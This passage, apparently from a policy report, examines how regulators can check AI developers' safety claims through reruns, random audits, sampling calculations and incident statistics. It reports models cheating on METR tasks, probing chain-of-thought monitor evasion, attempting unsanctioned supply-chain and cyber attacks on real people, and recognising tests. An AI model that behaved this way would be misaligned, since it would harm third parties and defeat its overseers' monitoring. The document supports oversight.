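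Readers easily mix up such figures. Astra's 99.9% circulated widely beside a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The technology site TNW, which had printed the comparison, later pointed out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the lower score came from the Standard harness. OpenAI had already complained about Sol's scores in July. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the scores tripled once the company kept the model's reasoning between steps and compressed its history. In that dispute the outsider had the lower figure, so a regulator should expect developers to contest outsiders' reruns, as well as outsiders to contest developers' results.

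The scoring rule can have an even larger effect than the harness. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that the model completes half the time. METR usually counts cheating as failure, because a model that extracts the hidden answer hasn't shown that it can do the task. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent harness. When METR discarded those attempts instead, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the 95% interval for the model's time horizon ran from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

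METR considered none of its three figures a robust measurement. It therefore relied partly on the long-term trend and partly on OpenAI's own scores from other tests, which the company had shared, to judge that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

The biology example comes from a 60-question test in Astra's system card. OpenAI compares the score with an expert baseline of 80%, and whether the model scores above or below that baseline depends on how refusals are counted. OpenAI published both figures and used the higher one, which it calls a conservative upper bound. A checker who had only the lower figure would need the transcripts, and could rescore them to find out how refusals had affected the result.

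These cases suggest that a regulator should first repeat the test exactly as the developer ran it, to check whether the reported number is accurate. It should then vary the harness, the budget and the scoring rule one at a time, which can expose selective reporting.

### The specimen's other claims

This method can only partly check claim B, that at most one session in a million yields disallowed weapons help. A checker can attack the safeguard to see whether it holds. When CAISI sent GLM-5.2 thirty openly malicious cyber requests, the model refused most of them, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks without malicious wording. A similar test might reveal a whole category of request that the invented company's filter misses. It wouldn't measure the rate in claim B, because that depends on what millions of users type. For the same reason, OpenAI cautions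 that the error rates in its own tests with difficult prompts don't represent average use.

Testers can also check whether a monitor works. AISI has a team that attacks the internal monitors of frontier AI companies to find out what they miss. These attacks help show how much protection the monitoring in claim C provides, but they can't confirm that the company monitored every session, because they would not reveal a cluster that nobody had connected to the monitor. Claim D, the record of incidents, has no test to repeat. Repeating tests therefore works well for checking measured results, partly for safeguards, and hardly at all for past conduct. Even for measured results, a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

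### What the government institutes do

The UK and the United States have public bodies that test frontier models. AISI measures models' abilities in chemistry, biology, cyber attack and autonomous work, tests their safeguards, and looks for unwanted behaviour. It works with Anthropic and OpenAI on a voluntary basis and has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. MeriTalk reports that CAISI made similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. The agreements cover testing before and after release, including in classified settings, and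 experts from elsewhere in government may take part. They also support "voluntary product improvements", so developers can ignore the findings.

Both institutes can get deeper access than an ordinary customer. CAISI often receives versions of developers' models with safeguards reduced or removed. AISI can switch off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests, which it describes as a privilege of a "trusted testing partner".

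The access still has gaps. AISI examined whether Astra could evade a monitor that reads its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. AISI found abilities that might help Astra do so, but had limited time and couldn't complete tests in which the model acted as an agent. It therefore made no claim about how well monitoring works overall. It also found that the software interface for users did not consistently supply summaries of the model's reasoning, with up to 80% missing on long simulated cyber runs. These findings appear in a section of OpenAI's own system card.

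Repeating dangerous tests carries risks. In July 2026, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its test systems. AISI found that agents in a cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It had given the agents live internet access and switched off the developers' filters so that the test would resemble what a capable attacker could do. OpenAI counts 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models. AISI has since changed the security of its evaluations. A regulator that set up its own laboratory would need similar protection before running any tests.

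### Published disagreements

The clearest disagreement with a developer's figures concerns DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open-weight model from China. DeepSeek's own results put it about level with leading American models that were then two months old. CAISI tested the model in April 2026 and found it comparable to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

CAISI did not report any false numbers in DeepSeek's results. It reproduced DeepSeek's score on the graduate-level science questions, and V4 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on public mathematics tests. But V4 did worse than Opus 4.6 on tests that DeepSeek had not reported. It scored 44% to Opus's 60% on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, and 32% to 46% on a set of difficult cyber challenges. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, which counters the suspicion that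 it chose tests to make DeepSeek look bad. Rerunning DeepSeek's own tests would probably have found nothing wrong, and only new tests showed how much DeepSeek had benefited from its choice of benchmarks.

Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI did agree that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding.

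Part of CAISI's job is to inform the US government about international competition in AI, so it isn't a disinterested party, and AISI's separate tests are useful for that reason. They put recent open-weight models, including these two, four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability. This is consistent with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched the cyber ability of a model from February.

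OpenAI and AISI report different findings about Astra's behaviour. OpenAI reports that the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within the limits of its task. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. AISI found that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both findings can be true because the settings differ. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* argues that OpenAI's results support the claim that Astra behaved better where OpenAI tested it but don't establish that it will respect limits everywhere.

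CAISI didn't need permission to test the two Chinese models or publish the results, but evaluators of closed models usually depend on the developer's consent. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR says that the review didn't change its conclusions and that it understood the review to be about confidential information. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public material, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act goes further than these voluntary arrangements by letting the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself and request access to do so.

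## The case for random audits and spot checks

Repeating a test does little to check claims about past conduct, such as claim C, that the invented company monitored all its internal agent sessions. Someone has to look at the records, and a large developer may produce more of them in a quarter than any agency could read. Tax offices have the same problem with returns, so they examine only a small share, including some picked at random.

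In a random audit, inspectors select returns, files or sessions by chance, so nobody can predict or avoid selection, whereas in a targeted audit they select ones that look suspicious. Supporters of random audits expect two benefits. Inspectors can use a fair sample to estimate how much misreporting there is across all records, and falsifying any record is risky because it might be checked. The estimate takes surprisingly few audits, while the deterrent effect depends on how likely an audit is and what happens to people it catches.

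### Random and targeted audits in tax

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) needs regular estimates of how well taxpayers comply so that it can plan and budget. Its ordinary audits can't provide these estimates. If examiners pick 100 returns because they look odd and find errors in 60, they still know very little about the rest.

The agency therefore also runs the National Research Program, which examines a stratified random sample of returns (Erard, *Compliance Measurement and Workload Selection with Operational Audit Data*). Statisticians sort the returns into groups, draw at random within each group, and weight the results by the group's share of all returns. The first round covered 46,007 returns. Laffie's *National Research Program* reports that examiners chose nearly 90% of them for face-to-face audits and accepted 5.5% as accurate without one. The next round was to start with about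 13,000 returns for 2006 (Physician's Money Digest, *New IRS Program May Send You to the Auditor*, 2007). Americans file well over 100 million individual returns a year, so that is roughly one in 10,000.

Such a thin sample can still support a national estimate, because precision depends mainly on how many returns the examiners examine and hardly at all on their share of the total. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) cite an IRS estimate that individuals underreported their taxes by an average of $278 billion a year between 2014 and 2016, or 16.7% of what they owed. The research audits mostly inform the agency. A one-in-10,000 chance of being selected for one will deter hardly anyone, so any deterrence has to come from the agency's much larger number of ordinary audits.

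A random sample measures only the misreporting that examiners can recognise, so the IRS adds a correction to its estimate for the noncompliance they miss. This correction was substantial in the studies that preceded the program. GAO's *Tax Gap*, from the US Congress's audit office, finds that the IRS has not examined the root causes of this undetected noncompliance.

The agency also uses the random results to decide whom to target. *Closing the gap* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2007) describes this as the real value of the audit program. Examiners record the errors in each randomly selected return. Statisticians then look for features that distinguish the badly wrong returns, and a computer program uses those features to score new returns so that staff can start with the highest scores. The trade article *The IRS's Intensified Audit Attack* describes the scoring program as comparing each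 line of a return with averages for people in the same category and profession.

A score built only from earlier targeted audits would tend to reflect the suspicions that prompted those audits. If examiners had never suspected a certain kind of deduction, the data would contain no bad examples of it. Random audits supply those examples. The IRS now uses AI models to help select its research audits, and GAO finds that the IRS's controls over these models don't fully match key accountability practices. Selecting returns this way can still produce a sound estimate, but the agency has to know each return's chance of selection to weight the results correctly.

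Random audits are unpopular because they burden people whom nobody suspects. Amid cost overruns and complaints of intrusiveness, the IRS ended an earlier version of its random audit program, which checked returns line by line. Audits by letter are cheaper, but Beer and colleagues find that they sometimes made taxpayers less compliant afterwards, while face-to-face audits generally made them more compliant. A regulator that only writes to a developer asking it to confirm that it monitored a particular session shouldn't expect much deterrence.

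### Random choice in financial audit

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit US public companies. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and certain areas within each, then read the working papers and interview the audit team. Most are audits that seem more likely to have missed a material misstatement, and the rest are chosen at random, according to the PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections*. The inspected firm can't limit or influence the selection, as the PCAOB repeats in its procedures for 2026. The risk factors include the audited company's industry, its market value and whether it has significant operations in emerging markets, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021).

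A firm could guess at such factors and take more care over the audits that match them. CFO, a publication for finance executives, found no evidence that firms could predict which audits the board would choose, but it reported that the board was adding random selections partly to prevent this. Jeanette Franzel, then a board member, argued that random selections might raise the quality of audits. James Doty, the board's chairman at the time, also asked whether some randomization would help the board judge how widespread deficiencies were (Whitehouse, 2015).

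Mixing the two methods doesn't by itself answer Doty's question because, as the Center for Audit Quality warns, the combined results don't come from a representative sample of a firm's audits. If inspectors find serious faults in 30% of the audits they open, the rate across the firm is probably lower, because they chose some of those audits as likely to have faults. An agency that wants the benefits of both methods has to label each selection as random or targeted and calculate the overall rate from the random ones alone.

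### Whether audits change what people report

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment with Denmark's tax authority on a representative sample of more than 40,000 individual taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

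The first audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, had also reported to the authority, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Overall evasion was modest because third parties report most Danish income. People whom the authority had audited later declared considerably more self-reported income, and so did people who received a letter threatening an audit. The letters had a larger effect when they stated a higher probability of an audit (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010, working paper).

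All four claims in the specimen report are self-reported. If a developer rents its computers from a cloud company, that company also has records that bear on claim C, much as an employer's accounts show an employee's salary. There is no such outside record when a developer runs its own data centre. If AI companies respond as Danish taxpayers did, audits will matter most for developers with their own data centres.

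Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested much more intensive auditing in a study of 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with public money. The usual chance of a government audit was about 4%. Olken randomly chose 283 villages to be told before construction began that they would certainly be audited. The auditors would read out their findings at an open village meeting. Criminal prosecution was possible but rare.

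To measure theft independently, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost with the spending the village had reported. Some material always blows away or sinks into the ground, so the team also built four short test roads to learn how much loss to expect from honest builders.

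In villages with the ordinary 4% chance of an audit, 27.7% of the reported road spending was missing, compared with 19.2% where an audit was certain. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time, and under one way of analysing the data the gap is 4.8 percentage points rather than 8.5. When culverts, retaining walls and other small works were included, the gap was 9.1 points and the statistical evidence for it was stronger. The engineers measured the roads before the final audits, and villages that had already been audited during construction did no better than the others. The improvement therefore seems to have come from the threat of an audit rather than from anything the auditors corrected.

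Olken's study is good evidence that audits deter, but weaker evidence that small random samples do. It compared a 4% chance of an audit with a certain one, and under the 4% chance more than a quarter of the money went missing. At those odds, an official who cares only about money will steal unless the punishment they expect if audited is more than 25 times the gain. Even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the spending was unexplained. The auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly procedural, such as missing receipts, and seldom prove theft. Audits had the most effect where the village head faced re-election within two years and so had more to lose from exposure. Missing spending in those villages was estimated at only about 6%.

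Cheating also moved to places where auditors didn't look. Villages reported the prices of materials almost exactly right, and the missing money was in the quantities, which are harder to check. The audits also led project officials to give more jobs to their own relatives, which the auditors did not examine. Similarly, if a developer knew that inspectors checked only whether the monitor had stored a copy of each session, it could store every copy and have nobody read them.

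### What happens when inspection days are predictable

Many American air-quality monitors run only one day in six to save money. In the early 1990s, a monitor on this schedule cost about $21,000 a year, roughly half as much as one that ran every day. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used to publish the monitoring dates for the coming year. A six-day cycle covers every day of the week equally often, so it gives a fair picture of air quality as long as nobody changes their behavior on monitoring days.

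Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, checked whether anyone did, using satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 around 1,193 sites on this schedule. The satellite, which passed over on both monitored and unmonitored days, recorded 1.6% more particle pollution when the monitors were off. This average gap is small, about the size of the difference between weekdays and weekends. But the gap exceeded 7% when a county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual legal standard, and it disappeared when the air had recently been clean. Pollution therefore fell on monitored days mainly when a bad reading would have had serious consequences.

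Hardly anything in nature repeats every six days, so the gap is hard to explain innocently. Zou also found no gap around sites that measured every day. At 490 sites that closed during the period, the gap was about 2.1% before they closed and disappeared afterward. Local governments may have helped produce the gap. They were about 10% more likely to issue a public air-quality warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy, on days when the monitors were running. Counties that break the standard face stricter rules and can lose federal money for roads.

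Monitoring one day in three seemed to help a good deal. The gap at those sites was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although Zou found signs of gaming at some of them. But the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) later found that pollution rose when certain monitors were offline. In Federal News Network's *Does your air quality data tell the whole story?* (2026), Paul Bergstrand of that office put the average increase in fine particles at 9% for sites on a three-day schedule and 4% for daily sites. Daily sites have no days off to exploit, so their gap must come from maintenance, breakdowns or other interruptions. His team identified no malicious behaviour, but he worried that someone could choose to service a monitor when they expected dirty air.

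Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 air pollution monitors for suspicious shutdowns and found clusters of them in 14 metropolitan areas. Reilly (2025), in *Watchdog warns industry could foil air pollution monitors*, quotes the inspector general's warning that a public monitoring schedule lets companies "adjust their emissions accordingly". The EPA did not publish its 2025 schedule and has agreed to keep later ones private.

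Regulators also need a rule for missing readings, because a secret schedule doesn't stop anyone from switching off a monitor. In an interview with Resources, Zou described the rule the EPA uses for power plants in its Acid Rain Program. If a plant's data are too incomplete, the agency fills the gaps with the highest recent reading, which gives the plant a strong incentive to keep its instruments running. A regulator of AI developers could similarly count any session with a missing log as unmonitored. It could also announce how many sessions it will check each year without revealing when. If it always checked the last week of the quarter, a developer would only need to be careful that week.

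### How many records to check

Suppose the invented company ran 400 internal agent sessions last quarter, 8 of them on the computing cluster that nobody had connected to the monitor. If an inspector opens 40 sessions at random, the detection probability is the chance that at least one of the 8 is among them. This equals 1 minus the chance that all 40 draws miss.

Let N be the total number of items, d the number of false ones among them, and n the number the inspector draws, never drawing the same item twice. The first draw misses with probability (N − d)/N. That leaves N − 1 items, of which N − d − 1 are sound, so the second misses with probability (N − d − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. Multiplying all n of these fractions gives the chance of missing every false item, and the detection probability P is whatever remains:

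P = 1 − [(N − d)/N × (N − d − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − d − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)]

If 8 of a developer's 400 sessions contradict its claim, an auditor who checks 40 sessions at random has about a 57% chance of finding at least one of the 8.

Usually the inspector has the opposite problem, and needs to know how large a sample will give a chosen level of confidence. Nuclear inspectors use a convenient approximation. A single false item escapes a sample of n with probability 1 − n/N. If the d false items escaped independently of one another, which is nearly true, all of them would escape with probability (1 − n/N)^d. Let β be the chance of missing all d that the inspector is prepared to accept. Setting β = (1 − n/N)^d and solving for n gives

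n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

For 95% confidence, β is 0.05. With 8 unmonitored sessions among 400, the formula gives a sample of about 125 (the exact calculation gives 124). The required sample grows quickly as false items become rarer.

| Unmonitored sessions among 400 | Chance that a sample of 40 finds at least one | Sample needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 380 |
| 2 | 19% | 311 |
| 8 | 57% | 125 |
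| 20 | 88% | 56 |

Random checks of 10% of sessions are much better at exposing repeated lapses than a single one, so the claim that every item is risky to falsify needs qualifying. A company that leaves one session unmonitored will probably escape detection, but one that leaves 20 unmonitored will probably be caught.

The total number of sessions has little effect on the sample size needed if the share left unmonitored stays the same. If the company ran 40,000 sessions and left the same 2% unmonitored, a sample of about 150 would still give the inspector a 95% chance of finding at least one unmonitored session. But if only one of the 40,000 were unmonitored, the inspector would have to open 38,000 to have the same chance of finding it.

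The formula requires the inspector to choose d without knowing how many false items there are. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks whether the operators of nuclear plants still have the material they have declared, bases the choice on harm. Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute* that the agency measures its chance of finding at least one defective item if enough items are defective to yield a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. If each container held one kilogram, a thief would have to empty eight, so the inspectors could set d at 8. They can tolerate a poor chance of noticing a single empty container because one kilogram isn't enough for a bomb.

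Nobody has defined a significant quantity of unmonitored agent sessions. Most would be harmless, but one long session in which an agent copied the model's weights to an outside server could be a disaster. If one is enough, d is 1 and sampling saves almost no work. The approximation also treats all items as equally important. *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* (Jaech and Donoho, 1989) points out that this is rarely quite true even of nuclear material, and examines how to adjust the sample. An inspector at an AI developer could similarly check every session with access to model weights and sample the rest.

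Inspectors also overlook things, just as tax examiners fail to find some of the tax owed. Suppose "monitored" means a person read the session, and an inspector can spot a faked review only half the time. The chance that an inspector checking a sample of 40 catches at least one of 8 fakes then falls from 57% to about 34%.

If none of the 40 sampled sessions is unmonitored, the inspector can be 95% confident only that fewer than 28 of the quarter's 400 sessions are unmonitored. That falls far short of confirming claim C, that all of them were monitored. If two of the 40 are unmonitored, claim C is false, and the best estimate is that 20 sessions were unmonitored in the whole quarter. But the 95% interval runs from 3 to about 65, so the inspector would need a larger sample to tell whether the failure was minor or widespread.

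### Drawing the sample from a complete list

These calculations all assume that the inspector draws from a complete list, which statisticians call the sampling frame. For claim C, the frame has to be the clusters' job records, because a sample of any size from the monitoring log would have a detection probability of zero.

The company should hand over the full list of sessions before the inspector draws a sample, so that it can't remove an awkward session afterwards. It should then produce the chosen records quickly, before anyone has time to write a convincing review of a session that nobody read. If "monitored" means only that the software stored a copy, the inspector may not need a sample, because a computer can check every job record against the monitoring log. Sampling is useful for the slower work of opening a record and judging whether the monitoring was real.

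The same method could check measured results such as claim A. A developer may report hundreds of test scores, and a regulator could pick some at random and rescore their transcripts. If 5 of 200 scores were wrong, a random sample of 20 would include at least one wrong score about 41% of the time. Because there are only a few frontier developers, a regulator would probably have to sample records within each company rather than sample companies the way a tax office samples taxpayers.

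Random sampling is a poor first step for checking claim D, that there was no reportable incident this quarter. Suppose one of 5,000 internal tickets describes an event that meets the legal definition. A random sample would have to include 4,750 tickets to have a 95% chance of finding it. A targeted search for tickets that mention disabled logging or hidden files might find it within an hour, if whoever wrote the ticket used such words. The inspector could then draw a random sample of the remaining tickets to check what the search had missed. But even if all 300 tickets in that sample were harmless, there could still be nearly 50 reportable incidents among the unopened tickets.

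## The case for comparing claims with incidents and misuse

Reruns and random audits examine the developer's own model and files. Harm can leave evidence that the developer doesn't hold, such as a hacked company's server logs or a police report. A regulator can compare this evidence with the developer's claims. Supporters argue that real use is a better test of a claim about risk than any trial run.

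Part of the argument comes from medicine. Clinical trials are often limited in size, duration and scope, as *Flexible Empirical Bayesian Approaches to Pharmacovigilance for Simultaneous Signal Detection* (2025) points out, so monitoring a drug after it goes on sale can uncover harms that the trials missed. Evaluations of AI models have similar limits. A laboratory may try a few thousand prompts, while the public opens millions of sessions, and some users spend weeks looking for a way around a filter. Ordinary use also largely avoids evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

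Incidents can also show that a claim is out of date, because the weekly count of disallowed answers will rise once a new bypass spreads. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) expect that if developers reported safety information, including incidents, outsiders could verify their claims. They expect this scrutiny to push less cautious companies to invest more in safety.

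### Turning a claim into an expected count

The regulator first needs a rate to compare with events. Claim B in the specimen report already gives one, stating that disallowed weapons help occurs in no more than one session in a million. A claim that harmful answers are "rare" would have to be turned into a number before it could be used this way.

The regulator then needs the exposure, meaning the amount of use in which the event could have happened. For a chatbot, this might be the number of sessions or users. For an agent that works overnight, hours may be a better measure, because a longer session has more opportunities for harm. The exposure also has to match the claim. If claim B covers only the public chat product, business customers' sessions should be left out of both the exposure and the count.

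Suppose users open 5 million sessions in a week. Claim B then predicts at most 5 events on average. The actual count will vary by chance, and if events are rare and independent of one another, it follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of 5, the chance of exactly k events is e⁻⁵ × 5ᵏ ÷ k!, so the chance of 14 or more is

P(14 or more) = 1 − e⁻⁵ × (5⁰/0! + 5¹/1! + … + 5¹³/13!) ≈ 0.0007

If investigators confirm 14 events, claim B is very unlikely to be true. Ten would be enough to reject it at the usual 5% significance level, because an average of 5 produces ten or more only about 3% of the time. With a week of complete data, investigators would find at least ten events about 93% of the time if the true rate were three per million, but only about half the time if it were two per million.

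The calculation depends on what counts as a separate event. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists whether a recurring failure is one incident or many among the field's unsolved questions. If one person found a bypass and used it in ten of the 14 sessions, the events weren't independent, and 0.0007 overstates the evidence against the claim. The regulator could count people instead of sessions, but claim B is about sessions.

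Finding the events is difficult too. Nobody can read 5 million sessions a week, so a developer would use an AI model to flag suspicious ones. Even if that model wrongly flagged only one harmless session in 100,000, it would produce about 50 false alarms a week, ten times the number of real events that claim B allows. People would have to read the flagged sessions to rule out the false alarms.

Now suppose that only one event in ten reaches the regulator. The 14 events appear as one or two reports, and claim B seems to pass easily. Knowing the reporting rate would help only a little. If claim B were true, the regulator would expect at most half a report a week on average, so three reports would cast doubt on it, but 14 events would produce three or more reports only about 16% of the time. Waiting would help more, because after ten weeks at the same rates the regulator would expect at most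 5 reports and receive about 14, the same comparison as with one week of complete data.

When no events are observed, statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high the true rate could be. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no events in n sessions is about e⁻ᵖⁿ, which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. The upper limit on the rate, at 95% confidence, is therefore about 3/n. Zero events in 5 million sessions would put the rate below 0.6 per million, which supports claim B. If only one event in ten is reported, zero reports from those sessions provide no more evidence than zero events in 500,000 fully observed sessions, and the limit rises to 6 per million.

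### Who notices misuse

No single source covers every event, and each tends to miss different ones.

| Source | What it usually covers | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reports | Grave events that the developer has discovered | Single harmful answers and most near misses |
| Developers' misuse reports | Prompts and accounts behind selected cases | Misuse that the developer didn't detect |
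| Victims | Damage and stolen data | Which model the attacker used, if any |
| Security firms | Malware and methods across many victims | The attacker's prompts |
| Public incident databases | Events in the news or submitted by the public | Minor or secret events |
| User complaints | Answers that upset or harmed the user | Help that the user wanted |

Most of these gaps apply to claim B. A disallowed answer that injures nobody isn't a critical safety incident under SB 53, and a person who wanted help with a weapon has no reason to complain about getting it. The reporting rate for claim B could therefore be much lower than in medicine, where patients who suffer a bad reaction to a drug have a reason to report it. Human reports matter a great deal for other failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of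 production incidents. Those were failures of a running service, so the figure mainly reflects what automated monitoring misses.

Developers' own reports contain the most detail about how people misuse models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and seven areas of harm, from cyber operations to biological misuse. Anthropic warns that these are the most notable and novel cases and "aren't typical misuse". OpenAI publishes smaller collections more often. Its June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), describes two groups of accounts, and its August report, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), describes one campaign. The October edition covers one Russian and one Iranian operation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind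 "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Collections like these show what attackers can do with a model, but nobody can use them to calculate how common misuse is.

Larger datasets have a similar problem. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but these are only the accounts that its automated safeguards and investigators caught. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. The nearly eightfold increase could come from more misuse, more users, better detection or a campaign against fake accounts. Anthropic can also ban accounts for using Claude in an unsupported region. Without the number of active accounts and a breakdown of bans by reason, regulators can infer almost nothing about risk from the increase.

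Evidence from victims can help fill gaps in a developer's records. Anthropic found a suspected Russian espionage group using Claude in operations that included compromising at least three companies that run hotel guest Wi-Fi. The group redirected guests' traffic and tried to install malware on their devices. Microsoft had already published a report on this method of theft in July 2026. Security researchers can examine the malware and the redirected traffic, but they need the developer's logs to learn which prompts helped produce them.

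When two sources overlap, a regulator can estimate how many cases both have missed. Suppose the invented company finds 20 operations that misused its model, security firms find 15, and 5 are on both lists. The company caught a third of the security firms' cases. If it also caught a third of all cases, there were about 60 in total, twice the 30 on the two lists combined. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the two lists are independent, but Anthropic shares intelligence with industry partners. This would put more cases on both lists and make the estimate too low.

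### Testing a public database against mandatory reports

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, checked how well the AI Incident Database, a public database that draws largely on the news media, tracks actual events by comparing it with reports of self-driving car collisions in California. They chose self-driving cars because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage each year.

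From 2019 to early 2025, the database recorded at most 4 incidents in any month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match. Allowing for late news coverage raised it to 0.20. The researchers then used each source separately to sort each month into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion". The two sources agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

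Some of this mismatch arises because the database included incidents outside California and incidents involving Tesla cars under human supervision, so even perfect news reporting wouldn't have reproduced the state's figures. The result is still a reason not to treat a rise in news stories as a rise in danger, especially for harms less visible than a car crash.

Mileage data also changed the interpretation of the database's own figures. Between late 2020 and late 2024, the number of incidents stayed roughly flat while companies drove many more miles, so incidents per mile appeared to fall. The fall could have been due to chance (p = 0.27), but the flat count didn't show that the risk per mile had stayed the same. Nobody has a comparable measure of exposure for deepfakes (faked images, audio or video of real people), so the researchers estimated it from how many people had bookmarked eight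 deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, a crude measure of how many people use them.

### How drug regulators use incomplete reports

Drug agencies have worked with incomplete reports for decades. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects to databases such as the US Food and Drug Administration's FAERS and the World Health Organization's VigiBase. *SurVigilance* (2025) describes both as main sources for monitoring drugs after approval. These databases don't record how many people took a drug without trouble, so analysts can't calculate how often a side effect occurs from the reports alone. Instead, they look for drugs with an unusual mix of complaints.

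The same method would work for AI models. Suppose a regulator has collected 2,200 complaints:

| | Weapons help | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| The invented company's model | 12 | 188 |
| All other models | 30 | 1,970 |

Weapons help accounts for 12 of the 200 complaints about the company's model, or 6%, compared with 30 of 2,000, or 1.5%, for other models. Dividing one share by the other gives the proportional reporting ratio:

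(12 ÷ 200) ÷ (30 ÷ 2,000) = 4

A common rule of thumb flags a pair for investigation if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and a statistical test suggests chance is an unlikely explanation. This pair meets all three conditions. The regulator doesn't need to know how many people use the model, because doubling the users would tend to double both kinds of complaint and leave the ratio unchanged. Under-reporting also cancels out if it affects both kinds equally.

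The ratio often doesn't reflect how the model behaves. A news story about the model and weapons could prompt people to report old conversations, raising the ratio without any change in the model. Unrelated complaints can also hide a signal. If 1,000 of the company's customers complained about a billing error, weapons help would fall to 1% of its complaints, and the ratio would drop from 4 to 0.67.

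Statisticians have developed alternatives to the simple ratio, including the likelihood ratio tests and Bayesian methods covered in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (2026). Some Bayesian methods move extreme ratios that are based on only a handful of reports closer to the average. *Flexible Empirical Bayesian Approaches* recommends estimating how strong a signal is, with a margin of uncertainty, instead of only deciding whether there is one. A regulator can use these methods to decide where to investigate, but not to check claim B's rate of one in a million, because they don't use the number of sessions.

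To test a rate, the regulator has to know what share of events people report. In medicine that share is usually small. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the side effects found by closer monitoring with those people reported. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%, according to the summary in *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*. The median was lower, at 85%, in studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs.

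If reporting about AI were similar, the 14 events that contradict claim B would be hard to notice.

| Share of events reported | Expected reports from 14 events | Highest rate compatible with no reports from 5 million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14 | 0.6 per million |
| 18% | 2.5 | 3.3 per million |
| 6% | 0.8 | 10 per million |
| 2% | 0.3 | 30 per million |

At the median reporting rate of 6%, the regulator would have about a 42% chance of receiving no reports. It also can't safely estimate the total number of cases by multiplying its reports by a standard factor, because reporting rates vary so much. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4% of 674 cases reached the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, 71.6% of patients with severe skin reactions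 had reports. One report could therefore represent 25 cases in the Canadian study but between one and two at the Australian centre.

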